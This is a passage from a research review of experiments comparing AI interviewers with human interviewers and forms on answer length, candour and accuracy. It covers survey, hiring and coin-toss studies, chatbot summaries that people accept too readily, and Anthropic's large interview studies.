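The slides also list a "bogus pipeline", in which researchers lead people to believe that false answers can be detected. This gives people who were shading their answers a reason to stop. If this technique changed answers a lot with the human interviewer and very little with the AI, that would be good evidence that people were already more candid with the AI.

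These are mostly tests of candour. To check accuracy, the researchers plan to repeat a question about immunisation and see whether the answers agree, but a parent who wrongly says that a child has had the measles vaccine could give the same answer both times. Comparing the answers with vaccination cards or clinic records would be a better test, but the slides do not list this comparison.

There is also a conflict of interest. Ceren Koca, the first author, works at HumanTruths, the company whose AI platform is being tested, and the slides already state that voice AI "can elicit more truthful responses". To limit bias, reviewers at Harvard will rate 150 to 200 transcripts without knowing who led each interview. They will assess things like misunderstandings and how much emotion people express, so their review won't cover all the honesty measures.

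The Gates Foundation's *HumanTruths, Inc* (2025) records an 11-month grant of $738,919 for the work, made in October 2025. The grant should have ended by about September 2026, but searches in early December found no published results. They also found no other completed randomised study, outside hiring, that compares a current language model with human interviewers on sensitive disclosure or social desirability.

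### Outcomes measured so far

The table lists what each study found when comparing AI interviewers with human ones. A dash means the study reported no result for that outcome.

| Study | Human comparison group | Length | Specificity | Comfort or preference | Disclosure | Candour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guven and colleagues | Randomised, 41 interviews | More per interview with AI, no clear difference per answer | No clear difference | — | Indirect: more skipped questions with AI | — | — |
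| Wuttke and colleagues | Randomised, 11 interviews | Longer answers with AI, but depends on typing or speaking | Lower with AI | Equal satisfaction, less interest with AI | — | — | — |
| Liu and Yu | Not randomised | Longer sentences with AI before matching, shorter after | More detailed examples with humans | Less anxiety with AI, by people's own account | — | Franker with AI, in the reviewers' reading | — |
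| Lang and Eskenazi | None | Shorter with AI, in the researchers' judgement | Less detail with AI, in the researchers' judgement | — | — | — | — |
| *AI Telephone Surveying* | None reported | — | — | Most at least as comfortable with AI | — | — | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | — | Some said they gave shallower answers | 5 of 15 more comfortable or willing to share | — | — | — |
| Chopra and Haaland | None | — | — | AI preferred | — | — | — |
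| Geiecke and Jaravel | None | — | Experts rated overall quality | Asked, but with no human interview to compare | — | — | — |
| Koca and colleagues | Randomised, 800 planned | Planned | — | Planned | Planned | Planned | Consistency check only |

The accuracy column contains no results, and the only result on candour is an impression from ten interviews. Confident statements that people are more honest with AI interviewers mostly cite research on older technology. Tirumala and colleagues' review of AI voice interviewers relies mainly on studies of recorded voices and other automated surveys. Lang and Eskenazi cite 2014 work on virtual humans. The Kenyan slides cite, among others, the experiment on students' drinking by Schuetzler and colleagues. In that experiment, the chatbot lost some of its advantage when its replies fitted the students' answers, as a language model's replies nearly always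 do.

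## Language-model interviewers compared with forms and with each other

Experiments comparing AI interviewers with forms have been much larger than those comparing them with human interviewers. Neither an AI interviewer nor a form involves a human listener, so these experiments mainly show what the conversation adds. People say more to an AI interviewer than they write on a form, apparently because it asks them more questions. Few of the experiments tested whether people were also more candid.

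### More questions and more reasons

Austin and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments in December 2024, with 2,243 American adults. They asked whether undocumented immigrants who meet certain requirements should have a way to stay legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. They randomly assigned people to five groups. The first only ticked an answer on a seven-point scale. The second ticked an answer and then typed a reply to one fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third ticked an answer and then talked to an AI interviewer that was told to ask at most three follow-ups. The fourth talked to the AI before ticking an answer, and the fifth only talked to the AI.

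The AI interviewer drew 70 more words per person on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than the fixed question did, more than doubling the length of answers. People also gave the AI an average of 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration (95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.85) and 0.63 more on tariffs (0.53 to 0.72). On average, 24 percent of people interviewed by the AI mentioned any given reason on the researchers' list, compared with 14 percent of those asked the fixed question. The typical survey took 12 to 14 minutes with the AI and under 7 with tick boxes alone, but satisfaction with the AI survey was just 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

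The design probably favors the AI slightly. The AI could ask several questions where the form asked one, and a form that then asked "Is there anything else?" twice might have collected some of the same reasons. The researchers also took their list of reasons from the AI interviews and counted how often those reasons came up in each group, so they would have missed any reason that people gave only on the form.

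In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2025) compared fixed follow-up questions with ones written by a language model. They asked 399 employees of a large technology company how important it was that AI systems respect values such as fairness and safety. Everyone used the same chat window, discussed three values and got two follow-ups on each. For a third of the employees, the follow-ups always asked them to elaborate and to give an example. For the rest, a language model wrote follow-ups to fit their answers, and half of these people also got a summary of the conversation to check at the end.

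Employees wrote an average of 258 words when the follow-up questions were fixed, and 255 and 242 words in the two groups with tailored questions. The tailored groups liked their interviews more, rating them 6.7 and 7.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the fixed version. This is close to a fair test of the rapport theory, and suggests that tailoring makes an interview more pleasant without getting people to write more.

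The tailored follow-ups did not seem to get deeper answers either in the 39 conversations the researchers read. Only 32 percent of the passages showed why the employee held a view, and 22 percent contained concrete evidence for it. One employee thought AI should never cause emotional harm, and the chatbot asked what steps would prevent it. The employee gave clear, detailed suggestions, such as not calling an overweight person fat, but never explained why this mattered to them. With only 13 conversations per group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and current models may well ask better questions.

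Even a single follow-up question can add a lot of detail. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to a web survey with or without a chatbot that could ask one follow-up per question. On questions about the economy and the country's most important problem, when the chatbot asked for more detail, the share of answers that coders judged specific rose by about 50 percentage points, and the share that included an explanation rose by nearly 40.

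In one of the researchers' examples, a person names inflation as the country's main problem, and the chatbot asks which aspect of it matters most. The person answers, "high prices of groceries". That answer is more useful to a researcher, but the person has hardly revealed anything. Word counts also showed that people's replies to the follow-ups mostly used the same vocabulary as everyone else's, which the researchers think suggests that the follow-ups may not have brought in new ideas.

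With those requests for detail, the average interview took six minutes instead of three, and 2 to 3 percent more people dropped out after the first follow-up. Those who finished rated the survey slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true drop in ratings is probably a little larger, because people who had left couldn't rate the survey. The chatbot asked a follow-up after at least 96 percent of answers, so its follow-ups are weak evidence for Barari and colleagues' conclusion that it could generally tell when an answer needed more detail.

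*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that conversation can reveal something a form misses. Employees at a consulting firm rated several themes on a form and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, the employee gave a favourable rating and later raised a substantial concern. Both answers may have been sincere, since someone can be happy with a manager and still object to the workload. The study also had no group that got an empty comment box instead of the AI, so it can't rule out that employees would have written down the same concerns. Employees were still guarded with the AI, and they softened their concerns and limited how far they went depending on how legitimate they thought the exercise was.

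### How explaining an opinion can change it

Later in the same survey, Austin and colleagues asked people to tick an answer to the immigration and tariff questions again. People who had explained their first answer to the AI were more likely to change it than people who had only ticked boxes, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 points on tariffs. This comparison accounts for the fact that some people change their answer even when nothing has happened in between.

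Overall, the AI group's answers moved away from the middle of the scale. The researchers measured each answer's distance from the midpoint, which can be at most three points. Compared with the group that only ticked boxes, the AI group moved outward by 0.064 points on immigration (with an interval of 0.007 to 0.123) and 0.045 on tariffs. An average shift of 0.064 would result if about six people in every hundred moved one point outward and everyone else stayed put. The effect is small, and the interval for immigration nearly includes zero.

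Explaining an opinion, whether to an AI or in a text box, may be enough to make it slightly more extreme. People who answered the fixed "why" question also moved toward the extremes, by 0.057 points on immigration and 0.024 on tariffs, though both results could be due to chance. The AI did lead more people to change their answers, since the fixed question raised the share who changed their immigration answer by only 6 percentage points.

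People who talked to the AI before ticking any answers were 0.35 points more in favour of letting undocumented immigrants stay than the other groups were at the same question (0.13 to 0.57). This difference was more than five times the size of the outward shift. There was no such effect on tariffs.

The AI probably did not argue people into this. The researchers had a language model check the transcripts, and it flagged the AI interviewer for correcting people in about 6 percent of interviews and pushing back in about 5 percent. Many of these cases turned out to be harmless requests for examples. Even if all of them were real and none overlapped, each would have had to move a person by about three points on the scale to produce an average shift of 0.35. Perhaps the conversation brought sympathetic cases to mind, or people assumed that an AI would approve of leniency. The wording also differed,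 because this group was asked to sum up now that they had "thought it through".

It is hard to tell whether the probes uncovered firmer views or created them, because either could produce the same answers. Suppose a woman ticks "somewhat agree" on immigration, tells the AI about neighbours who have lived on her street for twenty years, and later ticks "agree". She may have felt that strongly all along and ticked the first answer in a hurry. Or talking about her neighbours may have strengthened her view, as the theory of preference construction would predict.

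More answers from before the interview would help show whether it corrected a hasty answer or changed the woman's mind. If she had answered the question five times over the previous year and usually ticked "agree", it probably corrected a hasty answer. If she had never gone beyond "somewhat agree", it probably changed her mind. Her later behaviour could also help, such as whether she donated to a group that helps immigrants when given the chance. If probing uncovers real views, answers given after an interview should predict such choices better than quick answers do. Wuttke and colleagues mention that Chopra and Haaland's AI interviews about the stock market predicted what people did six months later. This suggests that such interviews can pick up something lasting, but the test here would be whether they make a person's rating more predictive than it was before. Asking again after a month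 would show whether the new opinion lasts, though even a lasting opinion could have started in the interview. Austin and colleagues couldn't tell whether new opinions lasted because they repeated the question within the same survey.

Researchers who combine an interview with a questionnaire therefore need to consider which to do first. In 2025, Wuttke and colleagues had people in Germany talk to an AI interviewer about migration and then fill in a questionnaire with all the migration questions from a major election study. They analysed 571 of the 1,039 randomly assigned participants. Most of the others dropped out or mistyped an ID number, so their records couldn't be linked.

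The interviews showed differences that the questionnaire missed. On an 11-point scale from easier to more restricted immigration, supporters of the Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal Free Democrats about 6.5. In the interviews, social cohesion took up 19 percent of what the Social Democrats' supporters talked about, compared with 9 percent for the Free Democrats' supporters. The interviews showed more about how people think than a rating can, but what people said wasn't especially personal. About half of it was claims and judgements, and only about a tenth was anecdotes.

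Everyone did the interview first, so it may already have shifted their questionnaire answers, as the researchers acknowledge. The study could not have detected such a shift among the Germans, even one as large as that among the Americans who talked to the AI first.

### Saying yes to a summary

AI interviewers often sum up what a person has said and ask whether the summary is right. Human interviewers also do this to guard against misinterpretation. It works only if people object when the summary is wrong.

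Barari and colleagues tested this with another group in their experiment. After each open answer, the chatbot put it into a category, such as "cost of living", and asked whether that was correct. If people said no, or if the chatbot had found no suitable category, they picked one from a list. Afterwards, three human coders categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question.

| Question | Chatbot's categories that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's categories that coders agreed with |
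|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

For every 100 categories the chatbot suggested for the reasons behind people's views of the economy, the coders would have rejected 33, but respondents rejected only 4. Respondents therefore accepted at least 29 of the 33 that the coders thought were wrong.

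The researchers attribute the gap to acquiescence. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while the coders thought 10 to 40 percent of answers fitted no category, depending on the question. The coders may have made some of the mistakes, though, since people know best what they meant. A direct test would be to suggest a deliberately wrong category to some people and count how many accept it.

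This might happen in an interview about people's needs. In an invented example, an AI interviewer asks a man what he wants from AI. He writes that he would like help with letters from the council, because he reads slowly and hates having to ask his daughter. The interviewer has a category for saving time on paperwork, so it asks whether he means he wants to spend less time on it.

The summary is partly right, because letters from the council are paperwork. He can agree with one tap, but to disagree he has to work out what is missing and perhaps go through a list. The missing part also embarrasses him, so he may be glad to leave it out. He taps yes, and the record now describes him as wanting to save time. It looks more reliable than an ordinary summary because he confirmed it himself. The next question might be about what he would do with the extra time, which takes the interview further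 from his problem with reading.

Some people do object to the AI's summary. Cuevas and colleagues quote an employee who complained that "the AI missed one of my most important points, even after prompting twice." A less persistent person would probably have accepted the summary, and the researchers would never have known about the missing point.

An interviewer can also encourage agreement by giving its own opinion. When an employee said that AI should be free of bias, the chatbot replied, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias", before asking its next question. That is risky in a study of the values AI should have, although some employees, including one who reminded the chatbot that "they are going to delete you after this", clearly felt no need to please it.

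Barari and colleagues suggest offering several categories and letting people select all that apply. The man with the letters might then choose "help with reading" if it was on the list, since he would no longer have to contradict anyone.

### Speaking and typing

Some AI interviewers let people speak and others require them to type, and this affects the length of a transcript at least as much as using an AI instead of a form does. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. Spoken answers had 236 percent more words than typed ones but only 28 percent more themes, so they contained less than half as many themes per word.

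People also rated their willingness to disclose about the same whether they spoke or typed, and 55 percent said they would rather type, for comfort and privacy. The spoken transcripts were longer, so judging openness by length would have wrongly suggested that people felt more open when speaking.

The German study of migration, by Wuttke and colleagues, gave similar results. People said a median of 556 words to the voice interviewer and typed a median of 222 to the text one. But dropouts were concentrated among those assigned to voice, and most people who had a choice picked text, so the voice transcripts come partly from a self-selected group who don't mind talking to a computer. Typing tired people, and their answers became shorter after about ten exchanges. Both groups felt that the interview captured their views much better than the questionnaire did, but many people, especially those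 who had typed, wanted an ordinary questionnaire next time.

*The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure* (Grau, Zierau and Blohm, 2026) comes closer than the evidence above to showing whether people are more candid when they speak. People gave less flattering answers about their good qualities through a voice interface than in text, while their answers about their bad ones did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that people who type have more control over their answers and use it to make themselves look better.

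This is a little surprising, because graduates in an earlier experiment gave less accurate answers to a recorded voice on the telephone than on a web form. Hearing a voice may make people more cautious, while having to answer aloud gives them less time to polish what they say. Which effect is stronger could easily differ between topics. Less flattering answers are not necessarily more accurate, since some people do have the good qualities they claim.

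### Five interviewers on the same model

Two AI interviewers can behave very differently even if they use the same language model. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) took five systems from earlier research and ran them all on GPT-5.4 mini with the same interview guides. Each system interviewed 30 people on each of three topics (obesity, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work), for a total of 450 people.

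A system called LLMRoleplay covered the most topics and collected the most relevant material. It asked a specific question about every item in the guide, asked for more detail when an answer was thin, and moved on when an earlier answer had already covered the next item. InterviewGPT tended to repeat a question when the answer wasn't full enough, and one participant told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question".

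In the original experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, InterviewGPT had the opposite problem and often failed to ask follow-up questions. The same prompt can apparently make one model too passive and another too insistent. In 2025, Wuttke and colleagues also tried to switch to GPT-5 shortly before their migration study, but the interviews lost focus and became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. A result from one AI interviewer may therefore not hold for the next version of the same system.

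Ivey and colleagues also found that thorough interviewing can make people uncomfortable without the interviewer detecting it. Participants who disliked sharing personal information were especially uneasy when they had to go into detail about things like discrimination. Instead of telling the interviewer, they often used a button to report the question or mentioned it in a survey afterwards. An interviewer moves on when people say they don't want to discuss something, but it may keep questioning those who don't say so, and their transcripts may be long and relevant even if they wanted to stop.

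Developers could miss this if they test their systems only on simulated people. The study mainly aimed to build such simulations, and on most measures they predicted the results with real participants well, with an average correlation of 0.86. The correlation for comfort was only 0.60. The simulated participants said openly when a question made them uncomfortable, which the real ones tended not to do.

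### Letting people edit the transcript

People might speak more freely if they could remove things from the transcript later. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including times they had hidden it. About a third could not edit their answers, and another third could edit them freely at the end. The rest could also edit freely, with help from an AI that highlighted identifying details, such as names and places, and offered to replace them with a placeholder or something vaguer. Both editing groups knew before they started that they could edit their answers later.

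With the AI's help, people removed 41 percent of the identifying details. Those who edited without help ended up with slightly more of these details than they started with, because some added to their answers. The answers remained about as relevant, clear and specific as before. Removing much of what people disclose about who they are therefore doesn't make a transcript less informative to researchers.

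Editing explains only part of the difference between the groups. The final transcripts contained 0.107 identifying details per message in the group that edited with the AI's help and 0.247 in the group that did no editing. But if the first group removed 41 percent of its identifying details, it started with about 0.18 per message, already well below the other group. This may be chance, or people who knew that an AI would check their answers for private details may have been more careful from the start. In that case, the feature reduced disclosure even though it was meant to make people feel safe.

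In Li and colleagues' experiment, nobody answered the chatbot's questions on a form or with a human interviewer, so the results can't show that people overshare with chatbots, although Li and colleagues see them as confirming this. The chatbot also asked directly about people's education and current job, so many of the identifying details were answers to its questions.

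## Job interviews and other settings where misreporting pays

Job applicants can gain a salary from a false answer, whereas people in most of the experiments so far could gain little except approval. Researchers have also run the largest randomised trials of AI interviewers in hiring, where employers record outcomes such as who gets an offer, who turns up on the first day and who stays. These records provide a partial check on the interviews, and research on values has no equivalent.

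The results carry over only partly to questions about values. Job applicants know roughly what an employer hopes to hear, and many of the questions concern facts, such as past jobs or willingness to work shifts. Someone asked what they want from AI has no obvious answer to aim for, and nobody will find out later whether the answer was true.

### Seventy thousand applications in the Philippines

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Of the 70,884 applications it received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could adapt their follow-up questions.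 The AI began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent got a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. The AI group also had a higher share who started work (6.62 percent against 5.63) and a higher share still employed after a month (5.42 against 4.62). These are relative gains of 12, 18 and 17 percent. Among people who started, about 82 percent in each group lasted the month, so the AI group had more people still employed after a month because more of them got offers and started work.

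That is still a good result for the AI, because a company that makes more offers would normally expect the extra hires to be worse. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in productivity.

The transcripts are the main evidence on how much applicants revealed. AI interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring. But a topic counted as covered if the interviewer asked about it and the applicant gave a relevant reply of at least three content words, so the count mostly reflects what the interviewer asked. Interviews also ended early when an applicant clearly didn't qualify, for instance by living too far away. This happened in about 25 percent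 of the human interviews and 7 percent of the AI ones, so human recruiters skipped some topics because they no longer had a reason to raise them.

In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says that the AI's consistency helps candidates reveal "their true type". The experiment did not test this directly, since it did not measure whether applicants exaggerated. The rate of job starts suggests, though only weakly, that applicants did not lie much more to the AI than to human interviewers about their qualifications. New hires had to pass the client's validation checks before starting, so such lying would probably have made more of them fail. Of those who accepted an offer, 73 percent started work after an AI interview, compared with 69 percent after a human one. Applicants may have been careful because they knew a recruiter would listen to the recording.

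Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored these slightly higher than their own, but relied less on those scores and more on a separate language test. Jabarian later took an unpaid post as the recruitment company's chief AI economist.

When applicants had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. The AI could interview them straight away, while a human recruiter had to find a time, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they felt safer with the AI. Applicants who got no choice rated the two kinds of interview as about equally comfortable and stressful, and the AI as less natural. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3 percent) than after a human one (6.0 percent), although only 14 percent of those invited to this survey completed it. In about 5 percent of the AI transcripts, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI.

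Applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which describes a follow-up analysis by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, suggests that applicants pick the interviewer they expect to impress more. If so, letting people choose their interviewer produces a selection effect that depends on what they hope the interviewer won't notice. The evidence is also limited to one provider, one labour market and one kind of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out.

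### No interviewer, or no human judge

People often use "AI interview" for something different, in which applicants record answers to set questions, no interviewer replies, and software scores the recordings. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of having no interviewer from the effect of being evaluated by AI. The researchers advertised programming, web design and content jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded audio or video interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. Within each recorded format, either AI or human recruiters would evaluate the answers.

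About 85 percent of applicants continued when they had no interview to complete. A live interview lowered this by 17 percentage points, and a recorded one lowered it by 45, to about 40 percent. The live group had only 94 people, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. In a separate experiment with hypothetical job processes, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and assumed the employer had invited more competitors. Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

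Long interviews with an AI that does respond can lose even more people. In *Better Together* (2025), which describes two randomised hiring experiments, only about a quarter of applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Those who finish are probably the keenest, so an employer who reads only their transcripts could easily mistake a selection effect for an effect of the interviewer.

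Avery and colleagues also had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting who had found a job a year later and how senior it was. Because both scored the same recordings, the AI's advantage came from how it evaluated the answers. The recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, bunched together, and depended heavily on the first answer. One weakness is that the researchers took the career data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. Someone who presents well in a recording may also write an impressive profile.

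For research on values, better predictions from an AI interview don't show that people were more candid, because the AI may have interpreted the same mixture of truth and exaggeration more consistently.

### Guessing what a machine rewards

Applicants who expect an AI to judge them may change what they say to suit it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed an AI values analysis over feeling.

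In one study, a comparison group described how they approach tasks with no mention of an assessment. They rated themselves 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, while people who imagined a human assessor gave themselves 5.60 and those who imagined an AI gave themselves 5.85. Imagining a human assessor therefore raised self-ratings by 0.18 points, and imagining an AI raised them by 0.43. The comparison group's ratings are probably the least strategic of the three, though they may not be accurate, since people flatter themselves in ordinary questionnaires too.

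The same thing happened when people had something real to gain. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they got into a pool of paid research participants. Those who expected an algorithm to judge their ranking placed the analytical attributes higher. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider why their assumptions about the algorithm might be wrong. It reversed when people had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition.

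So these people were acting on a belief about what the AI would favor, rather than simply relaxing in front of a machine or being polite to it. That belief could change in a minute. The shift was smaller, but still present, when people learned that an AI would make the first assessment and a human the final decision, as in many real hiring processes.

In exploratory results, people also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, and ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI to assess them. The drop in ethical and social considerations is the closest the hiring research comes to a finding about values. Someone who thinks of AI as coldly rational might tell an AI interviewer that they want it to be accurate and fast, and leave out that they also want it to be kind. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens outside an assessment.

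*Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues, in which hundreds of online job seekers recorded one-way video interviews. Applicants who knew that an AI would evaluate their recordings reported considerably more exaggeration and "deceptive embellishments" than those who expected a human. An analysis of the videos supported these self-reports, which alone would be weak evidence because people might just find it easier to admit deceiving a machine.

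The applicants defended the exaggeration as necessary when they couldn't tell what the AI tool was screening for. They were right that exaggerating to it carried little risk in this case. It scored applicants who stretched the truth as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down.

Another group learned in advance that the AI would look at facial expressions, the tone of what they said and certain keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. They behaved as authentically as people who expected a human judge. This is a little surprising, since they could have used these details to decide what to fake. *From Opacity to Transparency* acknowledges that transparency may reduce stress but also encourage opportunism. Perhaps these criteria were too broad to exploit, and a precise list of winning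 keywords would have made people behave less authentically.

Goergen and colleagues cite experiments by Suen and Hung in which using AI increased faking in some interview set-ups and reduced it in others, depending on features such as how much social presence the system had.

### Less flattering scores that predict less

A chatbot can also assess people's personality by inferring traits from what they write, without asking them to rate themselves. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, compared such scores with those from a traditional test, using a sample of 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro. The chatbot's scores were less open to social desirability bias, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. The study used statistical matching rather than random assignment to make the groups comparable.

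The two results may be compatible. Less shading should bring a personality score closer to the truth, but the score, like any survey answer, also contains random error, or noise.

On a questionnaire, job applicants can easily see that "I am always punctual" is the answer an employer wants. In a conversation, they can't easily tell which remarks the software will treat as signs of conscientiousness, so they have less opportunity to slant their answers. However, the software has to infer the trait from a limited sample of text, which adds random error to the score.

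The second effect can outweigh the first, as in this invented example. Suppose people's true conscientiousness has a variance of 1. On the questionnaire, shading and noise each add 0.5, so the scores have a total variance of 2 and correlate with the trait at 1/√2, or about 0.71. With the chatbot, shading adds only 0.1 but noise adds 2.9, so the total variance is 4 and the correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5. If the trait itself correlates with job performance at 0.3, the questionnaire scores will correlate with performance at about 0.21 and the chatbot scores at 0.15. In a sample of 159, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so only the questionnaire would appear to predict performance.

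Shading matters here only if some people do it more than others. If everyone added the same half point, the ranking would stay the same and the questionnaire would predict just as well. But if a company wants to know how satisfied its users are on average, a shared half point of flattery would bias the result, while noise in individual answers would average out. The same chatbot could therefore describe a population well even if it assesses individual applicants poorly.

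Shading answers may also predict success, because people who know how to make a good impression may do well at work. But Goergen and colleagues cite research in which people who faked more in assessments performed worse on the job.

### Coin tosses reported to a machine

None of the hiring experiments could measure exactly how much people lied. Maréchal and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2022) got around this by having people report something random. They ran two experiments with 848 people in total. In the first, 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs, about two dollars, for every toss they reported as a success. Nobody could check the tosses, but on average half would be successes by chance, so a group that reported many more must be cheating.

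If a group reports a success rate of p, the share of failed tosses that people turned into successes is:

cheating rate = 2p − 1

For example, a group that reports 60 successes in 100 tosses has misreported about 10 of its 50 failures, a cheating rate of 20 percent.

The researchers varied only how people reported the results. In every group, people gave one-word answers and the experimenters knew their names and email addresses.

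| How people reported | Who or what received the report | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call without video | A person | 7.6% |
| Text chat | A person | 11.8% |
| Voice call | Recorded messages in an experimenter's voice | 20.2% |
| Web form | No one at the time | 23.4% |

The differences between call and chat, and between recording and form, could be due to chance. People were more honest when a person was taking their report at that moment. A recorded human voice did not detectably make them more honest, and neither did knowing that an experimenter would later see their results and pay them.

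The students also told bigger lies to a machine. By chance alone, 5.5 percent of them would get eight or more successes, but 8.4 percent reported that many to a person and 20.9 percent to a machine. Reports of six or seven successes were about equally common with both. The students apparently avoided claims that would make a listener suspicious, and some stopped worrying about this when there was no listener.

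In the second experiment, new participants first did the task under identical conditions, then chose between the form and a call for another round. They split almost evenly, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round, so those who had probably cheated preferred the machine. An optional AI interviewer may therefore attract more people who plan to misreport, as well as people who are shy about telling the truth.

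These machines only recorded answers, and the students knew that nobody would question them. A language model can ask how someone got ten successes out of ten. Follow-up questions might make people more careful because a lie is harder to keep up under questioning, though an invented coin toss needs very little detail.

Having no listener made these students less honest, but it made the American graduates report their grades more accurately. The graduates could gain only approval by lying, while the students could gain money. Less fear of judgement can make people more or less honest, depending on what they stand to gain.

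### A user with a stake in the answer

Users of an AI product can also gain from a false answer if they think their answers will shape the product. Suppose a man spends most evenings chatting with an AI because he is lonely. If he expects no consequences, he might admit this to an AI interviewer but hide it from a human one out of embarrassment. Now suppose he has heard that the company is thinking of limiting long emotional conversations. He might lose those conversations if he tells the truth, so he tells the AI interviewer that he uses the product to practise his Spanish. The AI interviewer removes embarrassment as a reason to hide the truth, but he still wants to protect his access to the product.

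Another user wants higher usage limits, so she has a reason to exaggerate when she tells any interviewer that she couldn't do her job without the AI. If she behaves like the students in Zurich, she will keep her claim believable with a person and exaggerate more to a machine. The company can check her reported hours of use against its logs, but it can't check how badly she needs the product.

Her incentive is much weaker than the students'. They got two francs for every false success, whereas she is one of perhaps thousands of people answering, and her answer alone will almost certainly make no difference. Many people won't bother to exaggerate for so little. But exaggerating a need is easier than lying about a coin toss, because she can half believe it. A group of users who all want the same thing could also coordinate their answers.

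One result from the Philippines suggests that people don't always answer strategically when something they want is at stake. Jabarian and Henkel surveyed applicants about their interview at a randomly chosen time, either before or after the hiring decision. Applicants who were still waiting had more reason to praise the company, but they showed no sign of answering differently. The company had told all applicants that recruiters could not see the survey. An AI company that asks users what it should build can't offer the same reassurance, since it wants people to believe that their answers will matter.

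## AI interviews about values in large-scale use

At the end of 2025, Anthropic ran two large studies with an AI interviewer. In one, professionals described how they use AI at work, and in the other, Claude users described what they want from AI. Neither study had a comparable group answer the same questions with a human interviewer or on a form, so neither measured whether the AI interviewer changed people's answers. Some of the results are still relevant because Anthropic also has logs of how people use Claude, and a few participants put their transcripts online.

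Both studies used Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with instructions for interviewing. Researchers set the goals, Claude drafted the questions, and the researchers edited them. Each interview was a chat of about 10 to 15 minutes.

### Who took part and what they knew

For the first study, Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,250 people through crowdwork websites, which pay people for small online tasks. All of them had a main job other than crowdwork. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 from creative work such as writing and visual art, and 125 from science. They agreed to let Anthropic publish their transcripts. The instructions for drafting the questions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, which could have biased the questions towards the answers the researchers expected.

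The second study appears in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, Claude users who had signed up at least two weeks earlier could get a pop-up inviting them to an interview. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The results don't include people who closed the pop-up or people who had tried Claude and stopped using it.

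Two participants' transcripts, *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*, show the order of the questions. The interviewer first asked what they had last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their lives. It then asked what larger hope lay behind the wish and when AI had come close to fulfilling it. It asked only after the halfway point how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values. It ended by asking if they had anything to add.

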